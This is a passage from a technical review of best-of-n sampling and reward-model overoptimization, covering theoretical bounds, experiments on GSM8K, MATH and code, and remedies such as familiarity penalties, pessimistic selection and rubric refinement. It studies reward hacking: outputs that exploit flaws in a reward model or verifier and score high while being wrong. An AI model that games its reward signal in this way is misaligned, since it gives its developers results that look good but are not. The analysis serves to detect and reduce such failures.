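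They also prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n does as well in the worst case as any other method based on sampling and scoring, up to the logarithmic factor. Their proof assumes that each individual response has probability zero, which is nearly true of long answers but not of one-word ones. The upper bound extends to win rates against other opponents, such as a stronger language model. If the opponent is at most L times as likely as the base policy to write any given response, the first term of the bound grows by a factor of L.

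A large n can still do harm by this measure. In the earlier example, 0.1% of responses have a flaw that always gets them the highest scores. If those responses are actually the worst of all and the reward model ranks everything else perfectly, it orders 99.8% of random pairs correctly. The win rate of best-of-n rises from 50% at n = 1 to about 94% around n = 30, then falls to 92% at n = 64 and 37% at n = 1,000, which is worse than not selecting at all.

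Sriraman and Block also prove a guarantee that doesn't weaken as n grows. It applies to a rule that returns a random response from the top 1/M of candidates by score, which is in effect Taylor's quantilizer. The bound depends on M × d instead of n × d, so drawing more candidates only makes the cut-off more precise.

"Optimal" here means that no other method has a better worst case, but the worst case can still be useless as a forecast. In the earlier Gaussian example with equal variances, the reward model misorders 25% of random pairs, so n × d reaches 1 at n = 4, and from there on the bound excludes no outcome. Yet best-of-64 winners beat an ordinary response about 90% of the time, compared with the 98.5% expected from their scores.

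### Which assumptions make the difference

The two papers disagree mostly because they measure success differently. In the three-response example, returning the flawed response loses 0.4 in true reward, but that response still beats every ordinary one. Its win rate is 90%, against 95% for the best response. Best-of-64 returns it 39% of the time, so the overall loss is about 0.02 in win rate and 0.16 in average reward. Sriraman and Block point out that the earlier lower bounds depend on rare responses like this one, which hardly affect the win rate.

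Which measure is better depends on the use. The win rate is a natural choice when the data show only which answer people preferred, not by how much. But it counts every loss equally, whether the losing answer recommends a lethal dose of a medicine or contains a clumsy sentence. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error cannot guarantee a small loss in average reward, so their theorem gives little assurance to a developer worried mainly about rare but very harmful answers.

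A small squared error also doesn't guarantee a small pairwise error, or the reverse. The earlier reward model that always gives ten times the true reward has a large squared error but no pairwise error. For the opposite case, Sriraman and Block consider true rewards that are bunched together. Suppose that half of all responses share a high reward and the other half have low rewards that are almost identical. A tiny random error in each score keeps the squared error tiny but scrambles the order within the low half. The reward model and the true reward then order at least 6% of random pairs differently, however small the random error is.

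If every response is either right or wrong, the dispute over how to measure success disappears. A correct response then has a win rate 50 percentage points higher than an incorrect one, whatever the base policy's accuracy, so one point of accuracy is always worth half a point of win rate. Right-or-wrong grading also makes the average and maximum coverage ratios equal when the comparator is the base policy restricted to correct answers. Huang and colleagues' stronger theorem then applies, and both papers conclude that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal. Their conclusions differ for tasks such as dialogue and creative writing, where quality comes in degrees.

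### Defects that no test at small n can reveal

Both sets of bounds assume a known average error. In practice, developers estimate it from a finite sample, which contains little information about the extreme top of the ranking. Gui and colleagues bound how much the top fraction δ of scores can change the average true reward of best-of-n, and their bound is never more than nδ times the full range of rewards. Under that bound, a defect confined to the top 1/10,000 of scores can change the average by at most 1% of the range at n = 100, but by up to 63% at n = 10,000.

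Such a defect also barely raises the average error. If the reward model is wrong by 1 on the top 1/10,000 of outputs and perfect elsewhere, its root-mean-square error is 0.01.

Gui and colleagues conclude that no finite test can certify best-of-n for every larger n. Given any curve of true reward measured up to some n, they construct a second case whose curve stays as close as desired to the first over that range but later falls back towards the average true reward of an ordinary response. Suppose a developer samples 256 responses to each prompt and finds that accuracy rises all the way to n = 256. Changing the true reward of only the 1/25,600 of responses that the reward model ranks highest would move that curve by at most one percentage point. At n = 100,000, 98% of selected responses would come from that top fraction, so accuracy would depend almost entirely on their true reward. Testing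 more prompts would make the curve more precise up to n = 256 but would not extend it to larger n.

A sample can still support a guarantee when n is much smaller than the sample. Suppose judges examine 10,000 random base policy responses and find no dangerous one. A standard statistical rule lets them be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 responses are dangerous. Since the density ratio is at most n, at most about 3% of best-of-100 winners are then dangerous, even if the reward model scores dangerous responses above all others. For n = 10,000, the same calculation gives a bound above 100%, so the sample provides no guarantee.

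Developers can conclude more only by assuming something about the responses they haven't seen, such as that true reward keeps rising with the score up to the highest scores. But they cannot confirm this for the top 1/25,600 of responses by looking at 256 responses to a prompt.

### A reward model that ranks every pair correctly

None of these problems arise if the reward model orders every pair of responses correctly. The winner is then the candidate with the highest true reward, so no other way of choosing among the same candidates can do better, and adding candidates never lowers the winner's true reward. If there are no ties, the winner beats a new response sampled from the same policy with probability n/(n + 1), which is 80% at n = 4 and 98.5% at n = 64.

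The same reward model may be a poor guide for reinforcement learning. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that even a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly can make training extremely slow, and slower than one that ranks far fewer pairs correctly. The methods they study adjust the language model in proportion to differences in score, so they change it little if the responses it usually writes all get nearly the same score. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores. Shrinking every gap between scores by a factor of 1,000 would leave best-of-n's choices exactly the same, but it would cut the variance by a factor of a million and make this minimum training time 100 times as long.

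The common practice of rescaling scores corrects this kind of uniform shrinkage. It doesn't help if the reward model gives rare responses widely different scores and common responses nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues also show that a reward model can separate one language model's usual responses well and another's poorly, so its usefulness for training depends on the language model it is used to train.

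Coverage matters even when the reward model ranks responses perfectly. Sriraman and Block prove that, even when the scores equal the true reward, it can take roughly M candidates to match a comparison policy that is up to M times as likely as the base policy to write certain responses. If only one response in 1,000 is excellent, best-of-64 finds an excellent one about 6% of the time, however good the reward model is.

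## How reward models perform on selected outputs in experiments

A reward model with a small average error can still pick bad responses at large n, but we need experiments to find out how often real reward models do. The cleanest experiments draw the training responses and the candidates from the same base policy. If true reward falls as n grows in these experiments, the cause can't be that the training responses and candidates came from different language models.

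### Reward models trained on the base policy's own responses

Gao and colleagues ran such an experiment with a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. This base policy generated both responses in every training comparison. A 6-billion-parameter reward model labelled the comparisons, and its score counted as the true reward. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and ran best-of-n with each.

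To describe how true reward rose and then fell as n increased, they fitted a curve with two constants, α and β:

true reward = d × (α − β × d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

True reward is scaled so that the average base policy response scores zero. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak is at n = 10, best-of-n is no better than the base policy once n reaches about 740, and if the peak is at n = 64, this happens at nearly n = 900,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

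This formula was chosen using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well. It can't hold for every n, because it predicts that true reward eventually falls without limit, and true reward can't fall below that of the worst possible response.

The paper lists the winners for one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a small reward model of 12 million parameters:

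| n | Winner | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

At n = 10 the small reward model picked the right answer, a sponge, but it scored every answer it picked at larger n above the sponge. Gao and colleagues note that single prompts don't follow the average curve closely. The example also exposes a weakness in the design, because the "true" reward in this experiment is the score from the 6-billion-parameter reward model, which rated the pothole above the sponge. Gao and colleagues warn that different reward models' scores may be substantially correlated. If they are, a small reward model could share some of the larger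 model's mistakes, and the experiment would not count those as errors.

Strong selection lowered true reward even though the candidates came from the same source as the training responses. This rules out the simple view that a shared source is enough to keep the reward model reliable on selected outputs. The choice of base policy made little difference to the point at which true reward began to fall. A base policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher true reward and gained less from selection, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

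### Verifiers for school mathematics

OpenAI researchers had already seen a similar peak in a task with right and wrong answers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and trained verifiers to choose among solutions to them. A verifier is a reward model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct and learns from labelled solutions instead of comparisons.

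Cobbe et al. (2021) fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on about 7,500 math problems, sampled 100 solutions to each from it, and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer. They then trained a verifier, which serves as the reward model, on these 750,000 solutions. On new problems, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 solutions made the 6-billion-parameter model slightly more accurate than a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters. Accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. They suggest that a larger search eventually finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier".

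The verifier's training solutions closely but not exactly match the candidates. The language model wrote them for problems it had already been trained on, so they were probably correct more often than its solutions to new problems. The labels also contain errors, because some solutions reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

High-scoring solutions were not especially scarce in this training set, since about 1,900 of the 750,000 solutions would be in the top 1/400 for their problem. In the 90,000 comparisons of Gao and colleagues, only about three of the 180,000 responses would be in the top 1/60,000 for their prompt. A lack of high-scoring examples therefore more plausibly explains the errors at n = 60,000 in the later experiment than the fall after n = 400 in the earlier one. However, 1,900 examples spread over thousands of problems may not cover every kind of mistake.

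Cobbe and colleagues got better results when they chose the final answer by a vote among several high-scoring solutions. The vote worked best with only the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200. This suggests that the highest-scoring solution sometimes had a wrong answer that the solutions just below it did not share.

### Failures concentrated in code

Current reward models are much larger, and developers usually train them on responses from many language models. Gui and colleagues tested 13 such reward models on a public collection of responses known to be correct or incorrect. The responses came from four base policies: Llama 3 8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini. The collection has about 500 prompts for each of five tasks (mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions), with 32 responses per prompt. The 13 reward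 models and five tasks make 65 pairings.

For each pairing, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses to a prompt with the accuracy of all 32. In 59 pairings, the top four were correct at least as often as the rest. The other six were all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems:

| Reward model | Pairs ordered correctly | Top four minus average (points) | n with highest accuracy | Fall from there to n = 32 (points) |
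|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus-7B showed a rise followed by a statistically supported fall as n increased. Selecting with any of the last three reward models in the table was worse than returning a random program at every n above 1. The results for the other two are less certain.

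These reward models judged code poorly in general, not only at the top of the ranking. Four of the six ordered fewer than 50% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. Gui and colleagues used half of the prompts to predict whether a smaller n would help on the other half, and ordinary pairwise accuracy predicted this almost as well as accuracy among the top four. Given one case where a smaller n helped and one where it did not, the top-four measure put them in the right order 98% of the time, and pairwise accuracy did so 97% of the time. This comparison is imprecise because a smaller n clearly helped in only nine of the 130 test cases. But a developer who had checked pairwise accuracy on these programs would probably have seen the problem without running best-of-n.

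The wrong programs that scored highest looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to be valid Python, define the requested function and include a description of what it does. They were less likely to contain worked examples or checks. The comparison is only descriptive, so we don't know whether any of these features affected the scores.

The result also depended on which base policy wrote the programs. With Eurus-7B, the top four programs from Llama 3 8B were correct 13.0 percentage points more often than average, while the top four from Claude 3 Haiku were correct 12.7 points less often. From its peak to n = 32, accuracy fell by 1.1 points for Llama 3 8B and by 17.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku. The overall figure of −1.4 does not show this difference. The other five reward models in the table also had positive results for some base policies and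 negative results for others.

A reward model can therefore be useful for one language model and harmful for another on the same programming task. We would expect this if the reward model's training responses resembled one language model's programs more than the other's. But the experiment didn't measure that resemblance, and the mistakes in one model's programs may instead be harder to spot.

### Up to 256 answers to mathematics problems

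In a second experiment, Gui and colleagues had the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 problems from MATH and 1,319 problems from GSM8K. Four public reward models scored the answers. When the reward models received the question and answer in the usual format, there was no statistically significant fall in accuracy on either set.

In seven of the eight combinations, estimated accuracy peaked before n = 256, at values of n between 12 and 160. The estimated falls from the peak to n = 256 were at most 0.7 percentage points. Their confidence intervals all included zero, but the widest extended to a fall of 2.8 points. The later candidates therefore added almost nothing to accuracy, and a small decline remains possible.

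The earlier example of a changed chat format comes from the same experiment. For the reward model Tulu-3 8B, the researchers changed only what it saw alongside each MATH answer:

| Input to the reward model | Pairs ordered correctly | n with highest accuracy | Fall from there to n = 256 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | 64 | 0.5 |
| Answer alone, in the user's place | 58.1% | 4 | 6.0 |
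| Answer, with the question hidden | 69.8% | 96 | 0.8 |
| Answer, with another problem's question | 61.3% | 16 | 1.0 |

Only the 6.0-point fall was statistically supported. The reward model performed fairly well without the question as long as the answer stayed in its usual place in the chat format. Moving the answer to the user's place lowered its performance much more, and a likely explanation is that this format was rare or absent in its training data.

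Unfamiliar input can therefore make best-of-n fail, but selection didn't create the unfamiliarity here, because every answer had the unusual format, including low-scoring ones. The average true reward began to fall at roughly the 75th score percentile, well below the highest scores. On GSM8K, the results didn't support a fall for any of the four reward models under the same change of format.

### Ten thousand responses per problem

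The much larger pools of responses in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* show what happens at larger n. The problems come from MATH, GSM8K, a set of formal proofs and a set of programming contests. The six reward models were among the highest-ranked on RewardBench 2. The table gives their scores for answers to MATH problems by Llama 3 8B:

| Reward model | Mean, correct | Mean, incorrect | Standard deviation, correct | Standard deviation, incorrect |
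|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO-Llama-8B | −2.1 | −3.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| RewardBench 2 Llama-8B | −0.1 | −1.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 18 | 11 | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-1.7B | 6.1 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-4B | 17 | 11 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B | 8.3 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

Incorrect answers had a wider spread than correct ones with every reward model except Skywork-V2-Qwen-4B, which followed the usual pattern on GSM8K. With answers from the older language model Pythia-12B, the two spreads were within about 10% of each other for five of the six reward models.

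Across individual problems, correct answers had the higher mean and incorrect answers the wider spread in 71% of cases. If the scores were exactly Gaussian, accuracy would eventually fall towards zero in all of these. Average accuracy over all problems nevertheless kept rising as far as n = 8,192 for the four reward models with published figures:

| Reward model | All cases, n = 32 | All cases, n = 8,192 | Reward-hacking cases, n = 32 | Reward-hacking cases, n = 1,024 | Reward-hacking cases, n = 8,192 |
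|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 15.1% | 3.7% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 25.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 4.9% |
| RewardBench 2 Llama-8B | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 16.4% | 5.7% |

The gains are small given that the number of candidates grew 256-fold. A perfect judge would have produced much larger gains, because the chance that at least one candidate is correct rises quickly with n. Declines were most common with RAMO-Llama-8B, which is not in this table.

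Average accuracy did not decline partly because the scores were not Gaussian. The crossover formula gives an n* of about 70 for the Skywork-V2-Qwen-1.7B row of the score table, but average accuracy was still rising at n = 8,192. For four of the six reward models on those MATH answers, the scores of incorrect answers were skewed downwards, with an upper tail only about two-thirds the size of the lower one. Much of their extra spread therefore came from answers with very low scores. Best-of-n never selects those answers, so a larger variance among incorrect answers is a warning only if it comes from the upper tail.

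The sharp fall in the reward-hacking cases may partly come from reusing the same pool of responses. The experiment simulated best-of-n by repeatedly drawing n of the 10,000 stored responses to each problem. At n = 8,192, most draws include the highest-scoring response in the pool. If that response is wrong, simulated accuracy is low, even if the top response in a fresh pool would often be right. Many problems chosen because accuracy fell will have a wrong response at the top of the pool. For the two Skywork reward models whose accuracy fell below 5%, most of the fall came after n = 2,048, as we would expect from this effect. The average over all problems doesn't have this bias, because it also includes problems where the top response happened to be right.

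### What a falling curve shows about the cause

A falling curve shows roughly where in the ranking the reward model's errors lie, but not whether scarce training data caused them, because a feature such as polish may also cause errors on ordinary responses.

Gao and colleagues came closest to testing scarcity, because they varied the amount of training data. Training a reward model four times on the same 2,000 comparisons, rather than once, did not change the true reward of the outputs it selected, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially. The held-out error, measured as the average of −log(p), followed the same pattern. It was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 with 8,000 comparisons, where guessing gives 0.693.

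They also compared reward models that reached a similar held-out error in different ways. A small reward model needs more comparisons than a large one to reach the same error, so it has seen more high-scoring responses. If a shortage of such responses were the main problem, the small model should do better at large n. They found weak evidence that reward models with equal held-out error do about equally well at n = 1,000. This favours the view that best-of-n magnifies a reward model's ordinary errors, but it is far from conclusive, since a larger reward model might make up for seeing fewer high-scoring responses by generalising better.

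### Why the studies disagree about how common declines are

Yu and colleagues describe the rise and fall in performance that Gao and colleagues found as a common trend. They also saw declines in their own tests, as did Huang and colleagues. Gui and colleagues call such failures rare. A mismatch between training responses and candidates can't explain the difference, because average performance fell in both studies where the two matched. With public reward models, where a match wasn't guaranteed, performance mostly kept improving or levelled off.

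The size of n is a better explanation. Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy on GSM8K fall only after about 400 solutions. The later test on GSM8K stopped at 256, so its results would be compatible with theirs even if its reward models were no better. The tests on code and the other four tasks stopped at 32.

Reward models have also improved. Some of those in the 2022 experiments had only a few million parameters, and larger ones showed a smaller decline. Today's public reward models have between one billion and 340 billion parameters, and many were trained on much more data. Size alone does not prevent failure, however, since Nemotron-340B failed on code.

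Researchers also count declines differently. Gui and colleagues require a peak above n = 1 and a statistically clear fall, which excludes reward models that make results worse from the start. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* looks at individual problems, where declines are easier to find than in an average over all problems. The same reward model may improve on many problems and get worse on some, so its average accuracy can still rise.

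Pools of these sizes can also miss rare defects. The top-scoring flaw in the earlier example, which occurs in one response per thousand, would appear in about 3% of pools of 32, so it would lower accuracy at n = 32 by at most about 3 points. The confidence interval for Eurus-7B's fall ran from 1.8 to 10.0 points, so a test of that precision could easily miss such a small drop. Pools of 256 would probably reveal this flaw, because 23% of them would contain it, but a flaw that occurs in one response per 10,000 would appear in only 2.5% of them. With 10,000 responses per problem, 63% of pools would contain the rarer flaw.

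## Whether penalising or training on rare outputs helps

How well a remedy for best-of-n failures works is also evidence about their cause. If a reward model misjudges winning responses because its training data contain few similar ones, penalising unfamiliar responses or training on more of them should help. If the misjudgements come from selection alone, limiting how strongly best-of-n favours high scores, or adding any other evidence about which responses are good, should help just as much.

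### A penalty for unfamiliar responses

Yu and colleagues mark down unfamiliar responses with the help of a second neural network, the predictor. A reward model turns each response into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, before it outputs a score. The predictor learns to reproduce the numbers from the tenth layer, and it trains only on typical responses. It should then make small errors on responses like those and larger errors on unusual ones. The penalised score is:

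penalised score = score − λ × squared prediction error

Best-of-n then returns the candidate with the highest penalised score, and λ sets how much familiarity counts. The method depends on the predictor being inaccurate on unusual responses. Predictors that copied the reward model's architecture reproduced its numbers more accurately than simpler ones, but were slightly worse for selecting responses, probably because they were also accurate on unusual ones.

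In the main tests, the language model Llama 3.2 3B wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a small public reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored them. The predictor had trained on up to 5,000 of the language model's own answers to GSM8K training questions. Yu and colleagues also tried it on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult tasks from outside mathematics. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

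| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty raised accuracy at n = 512 on all three sets, as we would expect if unfamiliar responses were the problem. But that explanation does not easily account for the last column, where selecting the most familiar candidate, regardless of its score, beat the penalised reward model on two of the three sets and nearly matched it on GSM8K.

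Familiarity seems to be evidence of correctness in its own right. On BigBench-Hard, the most familiar of 512 answers was right 22.1% of the time. An ordinary answer can't be right much more often than 17.3%, because every method returns an ordinary answer at n = 1 and the reward model alone never scored above that at any n. Similarly, an answer that a language model gives repeatedly is more likely to be right than one it gives once.

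Such evidence improves selection even if the reward model is equally accurate on familiar and unfamiliar responses. In the earlier Gaussian example, where true reward and noise have equal variance, best-of-64 winners have an average true reward of 1.66. Suppose that familiarity also equals true reward plus independent noise of the same variance, so that the reward model's errors are unrelated to familiarity. Selecting on the average of familiarity and the reward model's score raises the winners' average true reward to 1.91.

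The familiarity signal probably came partly from the format of the answer. The prompt told the language model to end with its final number after a special marker. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the marker, and the penalty lowered it to 996th. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most answers contain the right number but some don't follow the format, and that familiarity filters those out. A developer could get some of the same benefit without a theory of what is unfamiliar to the reward model, by discarding every answer that lacks the marker.

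They also trained predictors to reproduce the output of a network with random parameters instead of the reward model's internal numbers. This is an established way to detect novelty, but it helped much less. The best mix of score and penalty gave 74.9% on GSM8K at n = 512, compared with 81.0% for the original method in the same comparison. The reward model's own representation of a response clearly matters, perhaps because the random network's output did not reflect the kinds of unfamiliarity that mislead the reward model, or because the reward model's internal numbers contain more information about format and correctness.

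Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on the base policy's answers as a stand-in for the reward model's training data, which came from elsewhere. The penalty therefore measures how unusual a response is for the base policy. A kind of response that the base policy writes often would get little or no penalty, even if it was missing from the reward model's training data.

Their theorem doesn't establish the cause either, because it assumes that unfamiliarity causes the reward model's errors. It represents responses as Gaussian vectors and assumes that the reward model is exactly right about the familiar directions and wrong only about the unfamiliar ones. Under further conditions, penalised selection approaches the best possible true reward as n grows, while ordinary best-of-n keeps losing a fixed share, which is about 29% if the errors are independent of true reward and have the same variance.

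A more direct test would use the prediction error to sort candidates into familiar and unfamiliar ones before any selection. If the reward model ordered pairs of unfamiliar responses less accurately than equally difficult pairs of familiar ones, unfamiliarity would be a source of error.

### Limiting selection by score alone

Huang and colleagues designed a method that limits how far selection can depart from the base policy. It maximises the average score minus a penalty on the χ² divergence, which is half of the mean squared density ratio minus one. The solution is simple:

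density ratio = (score − threshold) / β, or zero if the score is below the threshold

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, and the threshold is whatever value makes the probabilities add up to one. The algorithm estimates the threshold from the n candidates. It then goes through the candidates one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its density ratio, and returns the first one it accepts. In the experiments, it used ordinary best-of-n if it accepted none.

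Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.02. The threshold is then 0.8, so the method is designed to return only responses from the top 20%. Above the threshold, the density ratio rises linearly to 10 at the highest score. This maximum stays the same however many candidates the developer draws, whereas the maximum for best-of-n is n. The flaw described earlier, which occurs in the top-scoring 0.1% of responses, would appear in about 1% of this method's outputs, compared with 63% of best-of-n winners at n = 1,000.

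Huang and colleagues call the method pessimistic because it guards against wrong high scores on outputs that the base policy rarely produces. But the density ratio depends only on the score, so the method treats an ordinary answer and a bizarre one identically if both score 0.95. Any benefit therefore shows that the very highest scores were less reliable than they looked, but not that unfamiliarity was the reason.

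They tested the method with four language models and four reward models on GSM8K, MATH and college-level multiple-choice questions. The table gives results on GSM8K for the two reward models at either end of the range, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and the much larger ArmoRM. Each figure is the relative change in accuracy from an ordinary response, so a rise from 50% to 55% would appear as +10%. All results allow up to 8,192 candidates:

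| Language model | OpenAssistant, best-of-n | OpenAssistant, pessimistic | ArmoRM, best-of-n | ArmoRM, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |

With the weak reward model, the pessimistic method turned a loss into roughly no change or a small gain. With the strong one, ordinary best-of-n did better for all four language models, and by a large margin for Mistral-7B. On one GSM8K problem that Huang and colleagues examined, ArmoRM's highest score for any wrong answer was below its highest score for a right one. For such a problem, best-of-n is almost certain to return a right answer once n is large enough, and a method that sometimes accepts lower scores can only do worse.

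Across all tasks, the pessimistic method had the higher average in 28 of 44 comparisons and best-of-n in 15, with one tie, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers chose the best β for each case but left best-of-n at n = 8,192. When they also chose n well, the two methods performed about equally. Huang and colleagues expected this for tasks with right and wrong answers, because their theory implies that a well-chosen n is nearly optimal there. A small test on open-ended questions was too noisy to show which method was better. So for a developer who can tune n on labelled examples, the main advantage of the pessimistic method is that a badly chosen n does less damage.

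Soft best-of-n is a simpler way to limit selection. It draws n candidates, then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(b × score). If b is very large, it almost always picks the top candidate, and if b is zero, it returns an ordinary response. For candidates with scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, setting b to 5 gives the top one a 63% chance and the runner-up 23%.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, tested soft best-of-n on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, with another language model as the judge. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large n, but it fell less with soft best-of-n. Their upper bounds on lost reward favour ordinary best-of-n when the reward model is perfect, and can favour soft best-of-n when it isn't. Khalaf and colleagues present soft best-of-n as a hedge against the winner's curse. They also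 propose a version of best-of-n in which n is random, and an algorithm that finds the setting at which true reward peaks. None of these methods or results refers to the reward model's training data.

On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues found that a penalty for unfamiliarity held up better at large n than the χ² method, soft best-of-n or the random-n version, which all weaken selection. Combining the penalty with any of them was about as stable as the penalty alone. Prediction error therefore contains useful information that the score lacks. This is some evidence against the simplest selection view, that a developer only needs to select less strongly. It doesn't show that scarce training data caused the errors, since the extra information could again be about format or correctness.

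### Training on better responses

Another approach is to improve the reward model where selection relies on it most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, prove that errors among the best responses matter most in reinforcement learning. In theory, training with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. With scores converted to percentiles, the average true reward after training is:

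∫₀¹ Q(u) × k × e^(ku) / (e^k − 1) du

Here k is larger when the KL penalty is weaker, and Q(u) is still the average true reward at score percentile u. This is the equation for V(n) with different weights. At k = 10, the top tenth of responses gets 63% of the weight, compared with 65% under best-of-10, and the bottom half gets less than 1%.

If a reward model reverses the order of the top 40% of responses and ranks the rest correctly, the trained model's win rate against the original approaches 60% as the KL penalty weakens. If the reward model reverses the bottom 40% instead, the win rate approaches 100%. The theorem assumes that each score depends only on true reward, so it doesn't cover random errors that differ between equally good responses. It applies whatever causes the errors, so it would hold even for a reward model with plentiful training data on the best responses.

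The practical part of the paper is a better test of scarcity. Excellent responses are rare in samples from the base policy. Stronger language models produce them readily, but an ordinary reward model may learn to recognise the stronger model's style instead of its quality. To test this on medical questions, the researchers trained one reward model on 5,000 pairs from the base policy and another on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, then used each for reinforcement learning. The language model trained with the first reward model won 26.8% of comparisons against a stronger opponent, and the one trained with the second won 22.4%, so high-quality examples from a different model did not help on their own. Using both datasets raised the win rate to 30.7%, but left the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with expert-written criteria, almost unchanged.

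Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the ordinary reward model with a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. One language model writes the criteria and another checks which ones a response meets. To refine a rubric, they show the first model two good responses and ask it to add criteria that tell them apart. In a medical example, two answers gave the right diagnosis and tied at 18 points out of 20. The refined rubric included a criterion for whether the answer called for urgent imaging, which only one did.

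They then checked how often the rubric scores agreed with a judge, GPT-4.1, on pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. The high-reward pairs came from Qwen3-8B and the low-reward pairs from its weaker base version:

| Responses used to refine the rubric | High-reward pairs | Low-reward pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.8% | 66.7% |
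| Four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four pairs from 16 leading models | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The two rows with one pair each are the most informative because they differ in the quality of the examples but not in their number. Examples from the stronger Gemini model helped more on high-reward pairs, and those from the weaker one on low-reward pairs. This fits the scarcity explanation, that a scoring method improves most on responses like those it has learned from. However, the differences are only 3.6 and 1.2 percentage points, and sampling error alone could produce differences of about 2 points.

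The rise from 40.3% to 49.2% is larger but harder to interpret, because the researchers counted every tie as a wrong answer. A rubric that tied on 30% of pairs and was right about 58% of the others would have an accuracy of about 41%. Breaking every tie by coin toss would raise that to about 56% without making the rubric any better at comparing outputs. Refined rubrics tend to have more criteria, so they probably tie less often. Better results in reinforcement learning suggest that the improvement did not come only from fewer ties. On medical questions, the win rate rose from 21.7% with the initial rubrics to 34.4% with the refinement from 16 models, and the HealthBench score rose from 0.30 to 0.35. In longer training runs, overoptimization also set in later.

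The high-reward pairs in this experiment were ordinary responses from a stronger model, and best-of-n winners may have different faults. None of the experiments used best-of-n to choose outputs, so they support the scarcity explanation only indirectly.

### Labelling the winners

The most direct way to get training data about best-of-n winners is to label them. Zhang and colleagues describe regularly collecting new human feedback as the standard remedy for overoptimization, though a slow and costly one. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used best-of-n outputs in some of their later human comparisons. They suspected that their reward models were less reliable at high scores because the models had few training examples in that range.

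In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to label mathematical solutions that the current reward model scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that concentrating on such solutions made each label worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen ones.

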